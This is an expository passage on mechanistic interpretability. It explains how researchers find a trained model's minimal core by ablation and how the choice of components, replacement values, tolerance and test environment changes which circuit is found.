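# Finding a trained model's minimal core by ablation, and how the test environment affects the result

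## What a minimal core is and how it is defined

In neural network research, ablation means switching off part of a trained model and measuring how its performance changes. The word and the method come from biology, where physiologists have long inferred what an organ or brain region does from what an animal can no longer do without it. Most ablation experiments remove one or a few parts of a model, but some keep removing parts until the model is about to fail at a chosen task. The parts that remain form a minimal core, a set that still performs the task to an agreed standard but would fall below it if any more parts were removed.

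A minimal core depends on both the model and the test used to find it. A car would pass inspection without headlights if inspectors drove it only in daylight. Much of the difficulty of the method is in distinguishing parts the model doesn't need at all from parts it didn't need for one particular test.

### The removable parts of a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token with a vector, a long list of numbers that starts out as an encoding of the token itself. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and the model uses the output of the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced a description of each token's vector as a shared channel, the residual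 stream. Every part of the model reads from the stream and adds its result back.

Attention heads and feed-forward blocks do the computing. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At each token, a head takes a weighted mixture of information from that token and the ones before it. Feed-forward blocks (also called MLPs, for multilayer perceptrons) work on one position at a time. Each block contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron computes a single number from the stream and adds back a fixed vector scaled by that number. A layer usually consists of one set of attention heads followed by one feed-forward block.

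Because all these contributions add up, the final vector is a sum:

final stream = token encoding + outputs of all heads + outputs of all feed-forward blocks

Ablating a component means deleting its term from the sum or replacing it. Ablating a whole layer deletes all of that layer's terms, so the stream passes it unchanged. Ablating a connection is more delicate because it withholds one component's output from one later component while the others still receive it. Li and Subramani (2026) point out in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that any component can influence any component downstream of it, so any of these ablations can alter the stream that later parts of the model compute on. In their experiments, they set the chosen components' outputs to zero and check whether the most probable next token is still the right one. An average, or a component's output on a different input, can be used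 instead of zero.

The number of components in a model depends on how finely the experimenter divides it. The models that Li and Subramani examined have between 234 and 1,188 components if the units are attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if the units are single feed-forward neurons. Even 234 components have about 10^70 possible subsets, which is too many to test one by one.

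### Why researchers look for a minimal core

One reason to look for a minimal core is to explain how a model works, since a person can follow a dozen neurons but not hundreds of thousands. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero, then cut one down to the parts it needs to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Twelve nodes and nine connections were enough. Two neurons in an early feed-forward block detect that a quotation mark has occurred and whether it was single or double, and an attention head ten layers up finds that mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Another reason is to compress the model, because components outside the core use memory and computing time that engineers would like to save by deleting them. A more theoretical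 reason is to learn how little a capability requires. The same interest motivates proposals for a "cognitive core", a small model that reasons well while storing few facts.

### Six choices that fix the core

Write M for the trained model and V for the set of components that the experimenter is willing to remove. For any subset C of V, let M_C be the model that keeps C and has every other component of V switched off, with a replacement value r standing in for each missing output. Let s(M, E) be the score of the model in environment E, where the environment is everything outside the model that affects the score: the inputs, the prompt format, the scoring rule, any tools, and for an agent the world in which it acts. Finally, let ε be the tolerance, the loss of score that the experimenter will accept. Then C is a minimal core if

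s(M_C, E) ≥ s(M, E) − ε

and if, for every smaller set D contained in C,

s(M_D, E) < s(M, E) − ε.

Defining a minimal core requires choosing a model, a set of components, a replacement value, an environment, a score and a tolerance. Changing any of these can change the core. The score is strictly part of the environment, but it is listed separately because experimenters often change it while leaving the inputs alone.

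Most published definitions are shorter. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) gives the usual one: a circuit is the minimal subgraph of the model whose behaviour on a task is faithful to that of the whole model. The graph's nodes are the model's components, and its edges are the connections between them. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, note that researchers never specify a task formally and that in practice the dataset stands in for it. So "the circuit for addition" is the circuit for a particular list of sums in a particular format. The choices in two of these studies are as follows.

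| Choice | Gao and colleagues | Rai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Transformers trained on Python code, most weights zero | GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Components | Neurons, attention channels, single reads from and writes to the residual stream | Connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks |
| Replacement value | Average activation over the training data | Activation on a counterfactual prompt |
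| Environment | One of 20 hand-made tasks with two possible completions | A dataset of prompts for each task, such as adding two numbers |
| Score | Loss on the task | Faithfulness |
| Tolerance | A loss of 0.15 | By convention at least 80% faithfulness; in their own comparisons, a fixed budget of 5% of connections |

Faithfulness, the score that Rai and colleagues use, is the share of the full model's performance that the circuit recovers, counted from a baseline in which everything is ablated:

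faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the lead of the right answer over a wrong one, measured in logits, the raw scores that a model gives to tokens before converting those scores into probabilities. Suppose the full model has a lead of 5, the fully ablated model a lead of 1, and the circuit a lead of 4.2. The circuit's faithfulness is then (4.2 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 0.8. As a circuit grows, its faithfulness rises quickly at first and then slowly. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) observes that faithfulness reaches 1 only after many connections that matter little are added, so researchers usually study circuits with faithfulness somewhat below 1.

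The choice of tolerance can decide whether a set of components counts as a core. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that 79 attention heads keep about 60% of the model's margin for the right answer when all other heads are replaced at the position where the model answers. Those heads count as a core only if a 40% loss is acceptable. A larger set of 189 heads did better than the intact model. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which extracted small circuits from a model that continues children's stories, also found scores above the full model's. Its circuits of 20 neurons had an average faithfulness of 1.01, and it traces values above 1 to neurons outside the circuit whose net effect is to suppress the answer. The inequality above accepts such a core. This is useful for engineering but less satisfactory for explaining the model, because the core has lost something that the model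 does.

A stricter condition limits the difference in both directions, and on every input instead of on average. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, require the circuit's output to stay within a distance δ of the model's output throughout a continuous region around each test input, and use verification software to prove that it does. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, circuits found by checking sampled inputs met this condition in only 46.5% of cases. Circuits built to satisfy it were slightly larger, averaging 19 filters instead of 16. So far, such proofs work for small vision models, and each took most of an hour, while sampling took under a second.

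Everything outside V keeps running, so the choice of V is easy to overlook. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) finds sets of around eight components that can produce a given next token by themselves, but it ablates components at only one position. The rest of the text passes through the whole model, so any attention head in the set uses values that the full model computed. The paper claims that eight components need to be active at that position for that token, and does not claim that a transformer could run on eight components.

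### Pruning and circuit discovery

Engineers remove components to shrink a model, which they call pruning, while researchers trying to explain a model search for its core, which they call circuit discovery. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) argues that the two groups, which publish separately, perform much the same operation, because both replace some internal mechanism and test whether the model still does what it should. The groups differ in what they want to preserve.

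In a simple case, ablating a unit and compressing the model are the same operation. Suppose a layer passes its activations a to the next step, which computes Wa + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a constant vector. If unit j is fixed at the value c, it contributes c times its column of W on every input. Because this contribution is constant, one can add it to b and delete the column. The smaller network without the unit then gives the same outputs as the network with the unit fixed at c.

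A network reduced for compression only has to perform its task. If the reduced network is meant to explain the original, Asiaee also requires the remaining parts to play the same role as before. He tests this with interchange interventions, which run the network on one input, overwrite some of the retained units with their values from another input, and check whether the original and reduced networks change their answers in the same way. The two standards can give very different results. On a small image classifier, Asiaee replaced half of the 256 units in the last hidden layer with linear functions of the units he kept. Test accuracy was between 86% and 87%. Under interchange interventions, a reduction of the same kind agreed with the original network only 28% of the time, compared with 54% for a random choice of units.

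In pruning, engineers usually train the model again after removing components, which changes the first of the six choices. Asiaee used six methods, one of which picked neurons at random, to remove up to three quarters of the neurons in the final feed-forward block of DeiT-Tiny, a small image transformer. After ten more rounds of training, all six versions were within 0.7 percentage points of the original accuracy of 84.62%, and the best result, 85.30%, came from a random selection. This is encouraging for compression, but it gives almost no information about which neurons the original model relied on, because the retrained network is a different M.

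### A set from which nothing can go, and the smallest set

The second inequality in the definition rules out every smaller set inside C, which is a stricter requirement than it seems. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of six parts whose outputs combine by exclusive-or, which yields 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The model receives two bits, x1 and x2. Part v1 copies x2, v2 and v3 each copy x1, v4 and v5 each compute the exclusive-or of x1 and x2, and v6 always yields 0. The duplicates cancel, so the whole model outputs x2.

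Now consider the set {v1, v2, v3}. It outputs x2, as the model does, and taking away any single part spoils it. An experimenter who tests removals one at a time will declare it minimal. Yet v2 and v3 cancel each other, and taking both away leaves v1, which does the whole job. Hadad and colleagues call a set like {v1, v2, v3} locally minimal. The set {v2, v4} passes a harder test, since the exclusive-or of x1 with (x1 exclusive-or x2) is x2 and no smaller set inside it works; they call it subset-minimal, which is what "minimal core" means in the definition above. And {v1}, with one member, is the smallest of all, or cardinally minimal. (They also define a weaker grade, quasi-minimal, for a working set that contains at least one part it cannot lose. The full six-part model already qualifies.)

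Published checks often remove only one component at a time. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), for instance, ablates each member of a circuit separately and calls the circuit minimal if every ablation lowers performance by at least a set amount. This is enough if adding components to a working set can never break it, a property that Hadad and colleagues call monotonicity. If removing a whole group from a monotonic core did no harm, putting back all but one of its members would do no harm either, so the test would already have shown that the core works without that one member. The suppressive neurons in *Sparse Transformer* are a reason not to assume monotonicity in real models.

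A model can have more than one subset-minimal core. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) gives the example of x1 or (x2 and x3), with all three true. Holding x1 fixed guarantees the result, and so does holding x2 and x3 fixed. The two sets don't overlap, and neither can lose a member and still guarantee the result. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that the number of such sets can grow roughly as 2^n/√n, where n is the number of items. Both papers' results concern the inputs of a function rather than the components of a model, but the logic carries over. For example, if a model had twenty interchangeable components and needed any ten of them, it would have 184,756 minimal cores, all the same size.

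In large models, "minimal" therefore tends to describe the aim of a search more than its result. *Through the Looking Glass* presents all its sizes as upper bounds. Gao and colleagues' pruning method left in a few nodes with negligible effect, which they then removed by hand. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* reports on populations of heads rather than a minimal set.

### Keep-only and knock-out tests

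The definition uses a keep-only test, which switches off everything in V except C and checks whether the model still performs. If it does, C is sufficient. The more familiar knock-out test removes a few components and leaves the rest running. If performance collapses, those components are necessary. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a model trained on protein sequences, describes its keep-only test as the inverse of ordinary ablation.

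Knock-out tests need a control, since removing anything at all takes capacity away from a model. Li and Subramani remove an equal number of randomly chosen components of the same types and compare:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

By this measure, most of the circuits they found were necessary for their tasks, but many were just as necessary for other tasks. A component can be necessary for addition, for example, because the model uses it for everything. At the level of heads and feed-forward blocks, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuits of the five other tasks under one of their two discovery methods, and 5.4 points more under the other.

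Some sets pass both tests. In Gao and colleagues' sparse models, the circuit alone preserves performance, and removing it severely impairs the model. In general, though, passing one test does not guarantee passing the other. *Sparse Transformer* reports results for 16 circuits of 20 neurons each. On their own, 14 recovered at least 95% of the model's performance, but removing the circuit cut the probability of the predicted word to a fifth or less in only 11 cases. For some words, the circuit alone reproduced the prediction, but the rest of the model still made much the same prediction without it.

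The cause is redundancy, meaning several components can do the same job. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simplified model that neither result bounds the other without further assumptions. If each of n components carries a strong enough signal to determine the output alone, each is sufficient, but removing any one changes nothing. Someone using only the knock-out test would therefore dismiss every one of them. The opposite mistake is also common. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticizes papers that show a set of components is sufficient to change a behaviour and then call it the mechanism for that behaviour, when other pathways might work equally well.

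Papers define "sufficient" differently. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) calls a component sufficient if swapping its activation between a sentence with a singular subject and one with a plural subject shifts the predicted verb accordingly. The rest of the model stays on during this test, so a component can pass it and still fail the keep-only test. The paper uses "faithful" only for a circuit that still works when everything around it is ablated.

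### Training, discovery and test environments

Three environments are relevant to a minimal core: the training environment, where the model acquired its components; the discovery environment, where the researcher searched for the core; and the test environment, where the researcher or someone else later evaluates it.

The training environment shapes what the model contains. Gao and colleagues' models have neurons that detect quotation marks because the Python code they were trained on is full of strings. The discovery and test environments only determine which of the existing parts are used. For example, the model needs the quotation-mark neurons to close a string but not to close a nested list. The search will remove any component that the discovery environment never requires, and the loss shows up only in a test environment that does require it. If the training environment never required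 memory, the model may have no memory component to lose, and the absence of one from the core then reflects the training more than the demands of the task.

Researchers normally evaluate a circuit on inputs that were not used to find it. Rai and colleagues used 600 prompts for discovery and held out 200 for evaluation, and Li and Subramani used 1,000 and held out 200. Held-out prompts from the same source as the discovery prompts help show whether a result depends on the particular sample, but not how the core behaves when the environment changes. That requires a transfer test, which means evaluating the core in an environment other than the one used to find it.

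### A worked example: the memory agent

An invented example, small enough to check by hand, illustrates these definitions. An agent with three removable components moves through a room towards a goal. A steers by producing the next move from the goal's location. B stores that location, and C is a copy of B. In some training trials the goal stayed visible, and in others it disappeared after the first moment, so both steering and memory were useful. A can get the goal's location from the agent's view when the goal is visible, but needs B or C to supply it when the goal is hidden. A removed component outputs nothing. The score is the share of trials in which the agent reaches the goal.

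| Components kept | Goal visible | Goal hidden | 90% visible, 10% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A, B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A, C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B, C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the goal is always visible and no loss is tolerated, the minimal core is {A}. When the goal is hidden, there are two minimal cores, {A, B} and {A, C}. They are the same size and the score does not favour either, so a search that returns {A, B} does not show that C is useless.

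Knock-out tests on single components are misleading in the hidden condition. Removing A drops the score to 0, but removing either B or C alone leaves the score unchanged because the other takes over. Removing both would leave only {A}, which fails every hidden trial. B and C also look dispensable in single knock-out tests in the visible condition, but there it is because no trial needs a memory. Removing B and C together distinguishes the two cases, since the score stays at 1.0 when the goal is visible and drops to 0 when it is hidden.

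The agent succeeds on hidden trials if it has A AND (B OR C). In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyse circuits as combinations of such gates and prove that the smallest faithful circuit keeps every input of an AND gate but only one input of each OR gate. A method that rewards faithfulness and small size will therefore discard backup copies. Chen and colleagues' second criterion, completeness, is whether the task collapses once the circuit is removed. For the agent, the smallest removals that cause a collapse are {A} and {B, C}, and each of the two cores, {A, B} and {A, C}, contains at least one member of both. Hadad and colleagues prove more generally that, for monotonic conditions, a smallest core is a smallest set that shares a member with every removal that breaks the model.

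Real models can also have more than one such set. In *Through the Looking Glass*, a search found a sufficient set for 85% of predictions when it started from randomly drawn components, and for 89% when it started from components already known to matter. The typical set had six components either way. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, instead studied sets whose disturbance breaks an answer. He gave three small language models questions that take two steps, such as a Lion King riddle that leads through Simba to Scar, and overwrote 12 selected neurons with the values they take on the first step alone. In 28 cases the model then preferred the intermediate answer, Simba instead of Scar. For each of these cases, Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. A few neurons were often enough to change the answer, and in 17 of the 28 cases two subsets with no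 neuron in common could each do so. These subsets are more like {A} and {B, C} than like the agent's two cores, because the experiment disturbed some neurons and left the rest of the model running. Yavuz tested only subsets of the 12 selected neurons, so there may be alternatives that include other neurons.

The last column of the agent's table shows how the minimal core depends on the tolerance. On a mixture of 90% visible and 10% hidden trials, {A} scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If the required score is 0.90, {A} passes and is the minimal core. If the required score is 0.95, {A} fails and the cores are {A, B} and {A, C}, even though the agent and trials are the same. If a share h of the trials hides the goal, {A} scores 1 − h and passes whenever h is no larger than the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5%, both copies of the memory therefore count as removable on a benchmark that hides the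 goal in one trial out of fifty. Requiring a score of 0.95 on the visible trials and on the hidden trials separately excludes {A} however rare the hidden trials are, as long as the benchmark contains some.

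## Choosing which parts to remove and what to put in their place

Two of the choices that define a minimal core, which components to remove and what value to replace them with, can each change which parts of the model end up in the core. The replacement value also usually brings a second dataset into the experiment.

### From whole layers to single weights

Whole layers are the largest components that researchers commonly remove. Deleting one directly saves memory and computing time but reveals little about how the model works. A layer contains several heads and thousands of neurons doing unrelated jobs, so it can look indispensable even if only one of its heads is necessary.

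Attention heads and feed-forward blocks are the usual units in circuit discovery. A head is small enough to have a role that a person can describe, such as copying a name from earlier in the sentence. But heads and roles don't match one to one. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found that several heads together carry out some attention behaviours, such as attending to the previous token. Ablating such heads one at a time could make each look unimportant.

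Neurons allow a more exact description but require a far larger search. Many neurons in ordinary models respond to several unrelated things, so keeping a neuron for one function keeps its other functions too. Single weights are finer still and are a natural unit for pruning, but one weight in a dense model can rarely be interpreted by itself. Gao and colleagues could interpret individual connections because their training had forced most weights to zero.

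Experimenters can also divide components by position in the text. In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) count a head at one token as a separate component from the same head at the next token. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, so a 15-token prompt has 2,160 such components. Dividing heads this way can show, for example, that a head matters only where a name occurs for the second time. It works best when all the prompts share a template, since otherwise the same position plays different roles in different prompts.

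The remaining architectural unit is the connection between components. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that ablating a connection has fewer side effects than ablating a whole head, since only one later component receives the new value. Researchers can also isolate complete paths from input to output, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the test soon requires too much computation.

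### Directions in weight space

Heads, neurons and connections are divisions that come with the architecture. A capability might instead depend on a pattern spread across many weight matrices, in which case no list of heads would match it. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, look for such a pattern by training an edit that removes one capability and disturbs little else. They add a correction to each weight matrix W in the attention and feed-forward layers:

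new W = W + (α/r) BA

A and B are thin matrices, α scales the correction, and r is its rank, the number of independent directions it can have. With r = 2, the correction to a 2,000 by 2,000 weight matrix has 8,000 adjustable numbers instead of 4 million.

Training keeps W fixed and adjusts only A and B. The main term of the loss is log p(right answer) − log p(wrong answer), and lowering it makes the right answer less likely relative to the wrong one. Another term penalizes any output from the correction on ordinary text. Two more terms keep the entries of A and B small and push many of them towards zero.

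The capabilities that Fu and colleagues removed from Llama-3.2-1B included indirect object identification, the standard test case in circuit discovery. In this task, the model reads a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" and should continue with "Mary". The edit lowered accuracy by 0.43. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 11.1 to 11.2, and the average score on 24 kinds of held-out task fell from 0.50 to 0.49. For comparison, they used an older method, causal tracing, to pick ten important components and added noise to them. Accuracy fell by a similar 0.38, but perplexity rose to 104 and the average score fell to 0.04.

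This is impressive as selective damage, but it is weaker evidence about where the capability was. A trained correction could override the right answer late in the model without changing the computation that produced it. Fu and colleagues caution that the two directions need not be the only or the smallest cause. They also found that edits of rank 4 and 8 removed less than edits of rank 2 on three of the five tasks. Every rank-2 edit is also a possible rank-4 edit, so the weaker results must come from the training procedure. They don't support the idea that capabilities occupy few dimensions, as Fu and colleagues suggest they do. The test sets were also small, at 20 to 40 prompts per task, so a difference of 0.1 amounts to two to four prompts.

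Bushnaq and colleagues divide up the model's own weights instead of adding to them. They write each matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

The vector V in each piece determines what the piece responds to, and U determines what it adds to the output. Splitting 24 matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters produced 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. A second network estimates how important each piece is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, 205 pieces have an importance above zero at a token.

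Their training method has an unusually strict rule for calling a piece unimportant. A piece can have an importance of 0 only if removing it completely or partly, in any combination with other unimportant pieces, leaves the output almost the same. Checking every combination is impossible, so they sample some partial removals at random and use an optimization procedure to search for the most damaging ones.

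Partial removal matters because components can cancel each other out. If one component adds 5 to a word's logit and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so a search that only removes components completely may discard the pair. Halving only the second component raises the logit by 2.5, which shows that both were active. A search can miss the cancelling copies in Hadad and colleagues' exclusive-or model in the same way.

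Bushnaq and colleagues use this to criticize methods that learn a mask (a number for each component that sets how much of it to keep) and then ablate with that same mask. Such methods never test the discarded components in other combinations or at partial strength. They think the resulting circuits are very unlikely to pass such a test, and therefore unlikely to describe the model's real mechanism.

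The removal rule can change the size of the core found for a single prediction, as it did for "her" in the sentence "The princess lost her crown". The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A learned mask kept only six pieces, which raised the probability to 0.895. When the optimization procedure chose partial removals of everything outside the six, the probability fell below 0.0005. Masks trained to withstand such removals kept 150 pieces, and the probability then fell only to 0.443. The six pieces are enough to produce "her", but they don't suppress the other parts of the model that make different words more likely.

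They demonstrate the test on their own decomposition of a small model, not on the published circuits they criticize. It is also unclear how strict the test should be. Their full decomposition holds up reasonably well under about 20 steps of adversarial search but fails badly at 160. They accept that descriptions most people would consider correct could fail the test, because a perfect adversary could exploit random interference from unused parts.

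Deleting UVᵀ from a matrix sets that piece's contribution to zero, and zero is itself a replacement value. Their claim that working on weights removes the need to choose a replacement value is therefore only partly true.

### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

A hypothetical neuron outputs 9 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 11 when it is plural. Later components treat values below 10 as singular and values above 10 as plural. For each of the four main replacement values, the table gives the share of sentences in which these components still correctly identify the subject as singular or plural after the ablation.

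| Replacement | Half the sentences singular | 90% of the sentences singular |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact neuron) | 100% | 100% |
| Zero | 0 counts as singular: 50% | 0 counts as singular: 90% |
| Mean | 10 counts as neither | 9.2 counts as singular: 90% |
| Resample | 9 or 11 at random: 50% | 9 or 11 at random: 82% |
| Optimal | The constant with the lowest loss | A constant below 10: 90% |

Zero ablation sets the output to 0. This destroys both the information about number and the steady level of about 10, which other components may depend on. Li and Subramani point out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. The invented neuron never outputs anything near 0, so zero ablation gives the rest of the model a value it never received in training.

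Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference dataset. This removes whatever varies across that dataset and keeps whatever stays the same. The average is closer to the component's normal output than zero is, but it may still be a value that the component never produces, like the 10 in the table. Gao and colleagues, who use mean ablation, acknowledge that it can take a model outside its normal range in an unprincipled way and remove variation that performance depends on. In early tests, they found that a stricter condition, which uses the whole distribution of values instead of the average, was much harder to satisfy.

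Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another input. The component really does produce these values, but they may conflict with the model's other activations. For example, a neuron signalling "plural" can end up beside a head that has just processed a singular noun. In many experiments the other input is a counterfactual prompt, which matches the original except for the detail under study. This removes very little information, because everything the two prompts share remains in place. If every sentence in the example had a twin with the opposite grammatical number, resampling from the twin would give the wrong grammatical number every time.

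Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced, replaces the output with the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of L(M_A(x, a), M(x)) over the inputs x

M(x) is the intact model's prediction, M_A(x, a) is the prediction with component A fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two predictions are. The procedure normally starts with a set to the mean, runs the model, and adjusts a by gradient descent until the loss stops falling.

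An ablation can hurt a model in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information the model needed, and it is what an experimenter wants to measure. Spoofing is harm done by the replacement itself. The replacement value may make the model respond as if to a different input, or it may conflict with the other components and produce a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

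A constant carries no information about the current input, so every constant removes the same information. Optimal ablation uses the constant that gives the lowest loss, and so adds the least spoofing. Independent resampling can't do better, because the average loss over many random values is never lower than the loss for the best single value. Any loss beyond that of optimal ablation therefore comes from spoofing. On the indirect-object task, the loss from optimal ablation for the median component was 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation, 17.7% of that from resampling and 11.1% of that from zero ablation. By this account, spoofing produced about two thirds of a typical component's apparent importance under mean ablation and almost nine tenths under zero ablation.

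The effect on whole circuits is also large. When circuits were limited to 1,000 connections, the best one under optimal ablation had a loss 62% below the best under mean ablation and 88% below the best under resampling. However, the procedure fits the constants to the task, so a constant can hold anything that is true of every prompt in the task, such as the fact that the next word is a name. A circuit can then leave out the components that the model normally uses to work this out.

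### How the reference dataset enters the ablation

All these replacement values except zero come from a dataset. The environment therefore affects the experiment through both the prompts used to score the circuit and the prompts that supply the replacement. In the table, changing the share of singular sentences moved the mean from 10 to 9.2. On the lopsided dataset, an experimenter who accepts a 10% loss would conclude that the model doesn't need the neuron.

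Hsu and colleagues' method finds circuits by splitting activations algebraically instead of ablating components one by one, but it has the same dependence. The part of an activation that they treat as relevant is often its deviation from the mean over some distribution.

Miller and colleagues give a clear example in a tiny transformer whose weights come from a compiler, so its correct mechanism is known. The model reports what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resampling replaces these positions with identical ones, so the connection looks removable. Zero ablation erases the positions, so the connection must be kept. Earlier researchers had taken the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer when grading three search methods based on resampling, and none of the methods fully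 recovered it. When Miller and colleagues graded the methods against the resampling circuit, and made all three work on connections, each recovered it perfectly. Either circuit can be correct, depending on whether the task is defined to include working out positions.

### Faithfulness and its baseline

The replacement value also affects a circuit's faithfulness, because it changes two of the three terms in the formula:

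f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The choice of replacement for the missing outputs affects the circuit's lead for the right answer, m(C), and the fully ablated model's lead, m(∅), but not the intact model's lead, m(M).

Suppose that m(M) = 4, m(C) = 3 and m(∅) = −1. Then f = (3 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.8, which meets the customary threshold of 80%. If a different replacement value raises m(∅) to 2 while m(C) stays at 3, then f = (3 − 2) / (4 − 2) = 0.5, and the circuit fails. In practice m(C) would change too, but the example shows that the baseline alone can determine whether the circuit passes. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers ablated the rest of the model.

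*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also measures completeness, on the same scale as faithfulness, by ablating the circuit and keeping the rest of the model. Like faithfulness, completeness depends on m(∅). A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. If removing the circuit in the first example left a lead of −0.5, its completeness would be (−0.5 + 1) / (4 + 1), or 0.1, so the rest of the model could do little without it.

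### Testing the indirect-object circuit

Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda had already compared a few ablation settings, but Miller and colleagues were the first to show systematically how much a published circuit's score depends on them. They listed six choices that define an ablation and found that seven well-known studies had each used a different combination. Their main test case was the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small, which Kevin Wang and colleagues had identified by hand.

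The task uses 15 sentence templates with two names in either order. To get the replacement values, the researchers fill the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The score is the circuit's average preference for the right name over the wrong one, as a percentage of the full model's. It subtracts no baseline, so it equals faithfulness only if the fully ablated model has no preference between the names. Wang and colleagues kept the circuit's heads at specific token positions, replaced everything else with mean values, and obtained 87%. Miller and colleagues then varied this procedure.

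| Change to the procedure | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole components | Much higher, with a median well over 100% at specific positions |
| Resample instead of using the mean | Lower, but statistically significant only for whole components |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Average over more three-name prompts | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

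The score well over 100% is awkward because it comes from the version of the test that most closely matches the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues, who specified their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions. Like the circuits in *Sparse Transformer* that outscored their model, this one must leave out something that suppresses the correct answer.

The order of averaging matters when the full model's lead is small on some prompts. Suppose the full model has leads of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has leads of 3 and 1.5. Averaging the leads first gives 2.25 / 2.5, or 90%. Averaging the percentages gives (75% + 150%) / 2, or 112.5%. In the real data, a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, which happens when the full model barely prefers either name.

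Even when the procedure was fixed, scores varied widely between prompts, and the circuit matched the model much better on average than on individual prompts. Miller and colleagues found similar problems in two other published circuits. They argue that with another ablation method, Wang and colleagues might have included different connections and so described a different algorithm.

### What later studies have confirmed and changed

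Small circuits seem especially likely to fail when the type of replacement value changes. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) searched for circuits using resampled values and then tested some of them with means. On a task of completing Python documentation, a circuit of 64 connections in Gemma-3-1B and one of 512 in Llama-3.2-3B both scored 0.00 under mean ablation, while one of 512 in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Circuits that withstood the change generally kept most of the model's connections. This is a particular problem for minimal cores, because the closer a search gets to the minimum, the more of the model consists of replacement values.

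Changing the replacement value can also reverse a study's conclusion. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether circuits found on one band of inputs work better on that band than on others. With resampled activations, the circuits had a small but statistically significant advantage on their own band in every model. With means, the advantage was not significant in any model. With zeros, it vanished and even reversed in two models. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations rather than from real specialization. The mean-ablation result is less informative for the larger models, because the core shared by all the circuits had almost no accuracy there.

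When a test keeps only the selected components, zero ablation of the rest can make the wrong selection look good. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which adapts models to languages with little training data, compared several ways of choosing attention heads. In Llama-3B, one selection did very well when every other head was set to zero, but removing that selection did much less harm than removing the paper's own circuit. Other heads may have been able to do the same job, or zeroing them may have stopped some of them from interfering.

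Some results are the same whichever replacement value is used. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied models that see sums whose answers are all one too high and learn to continue the pattern. Ablating the heads responsible for the extra one returned the model to ordinary addition. Accuracy fell to 0% on the altered sums and rose to 100% on normal sums, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value specific to each prompt. The effect was very large, and this knock-out test removed only selected heads, so most of the model was still running normally.

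Choosing a test that suits the question can also help, and it seems to make the choice of replacement value matter less. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for backup heads in GPT-2 Small, which take over the indirect-object task when the usual heads fail. It scored each method by how reliably it ranks backups above other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ablating heads one at a time was a poor way to find backups with any replacement, scoring 0.60 with zeros, 0.75 with means, and in between with resampling and random noise. A ranking that accounts for heads ablated together scored 0.94 to 0.97 with all four replacements.

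### Matching the ablation to the question

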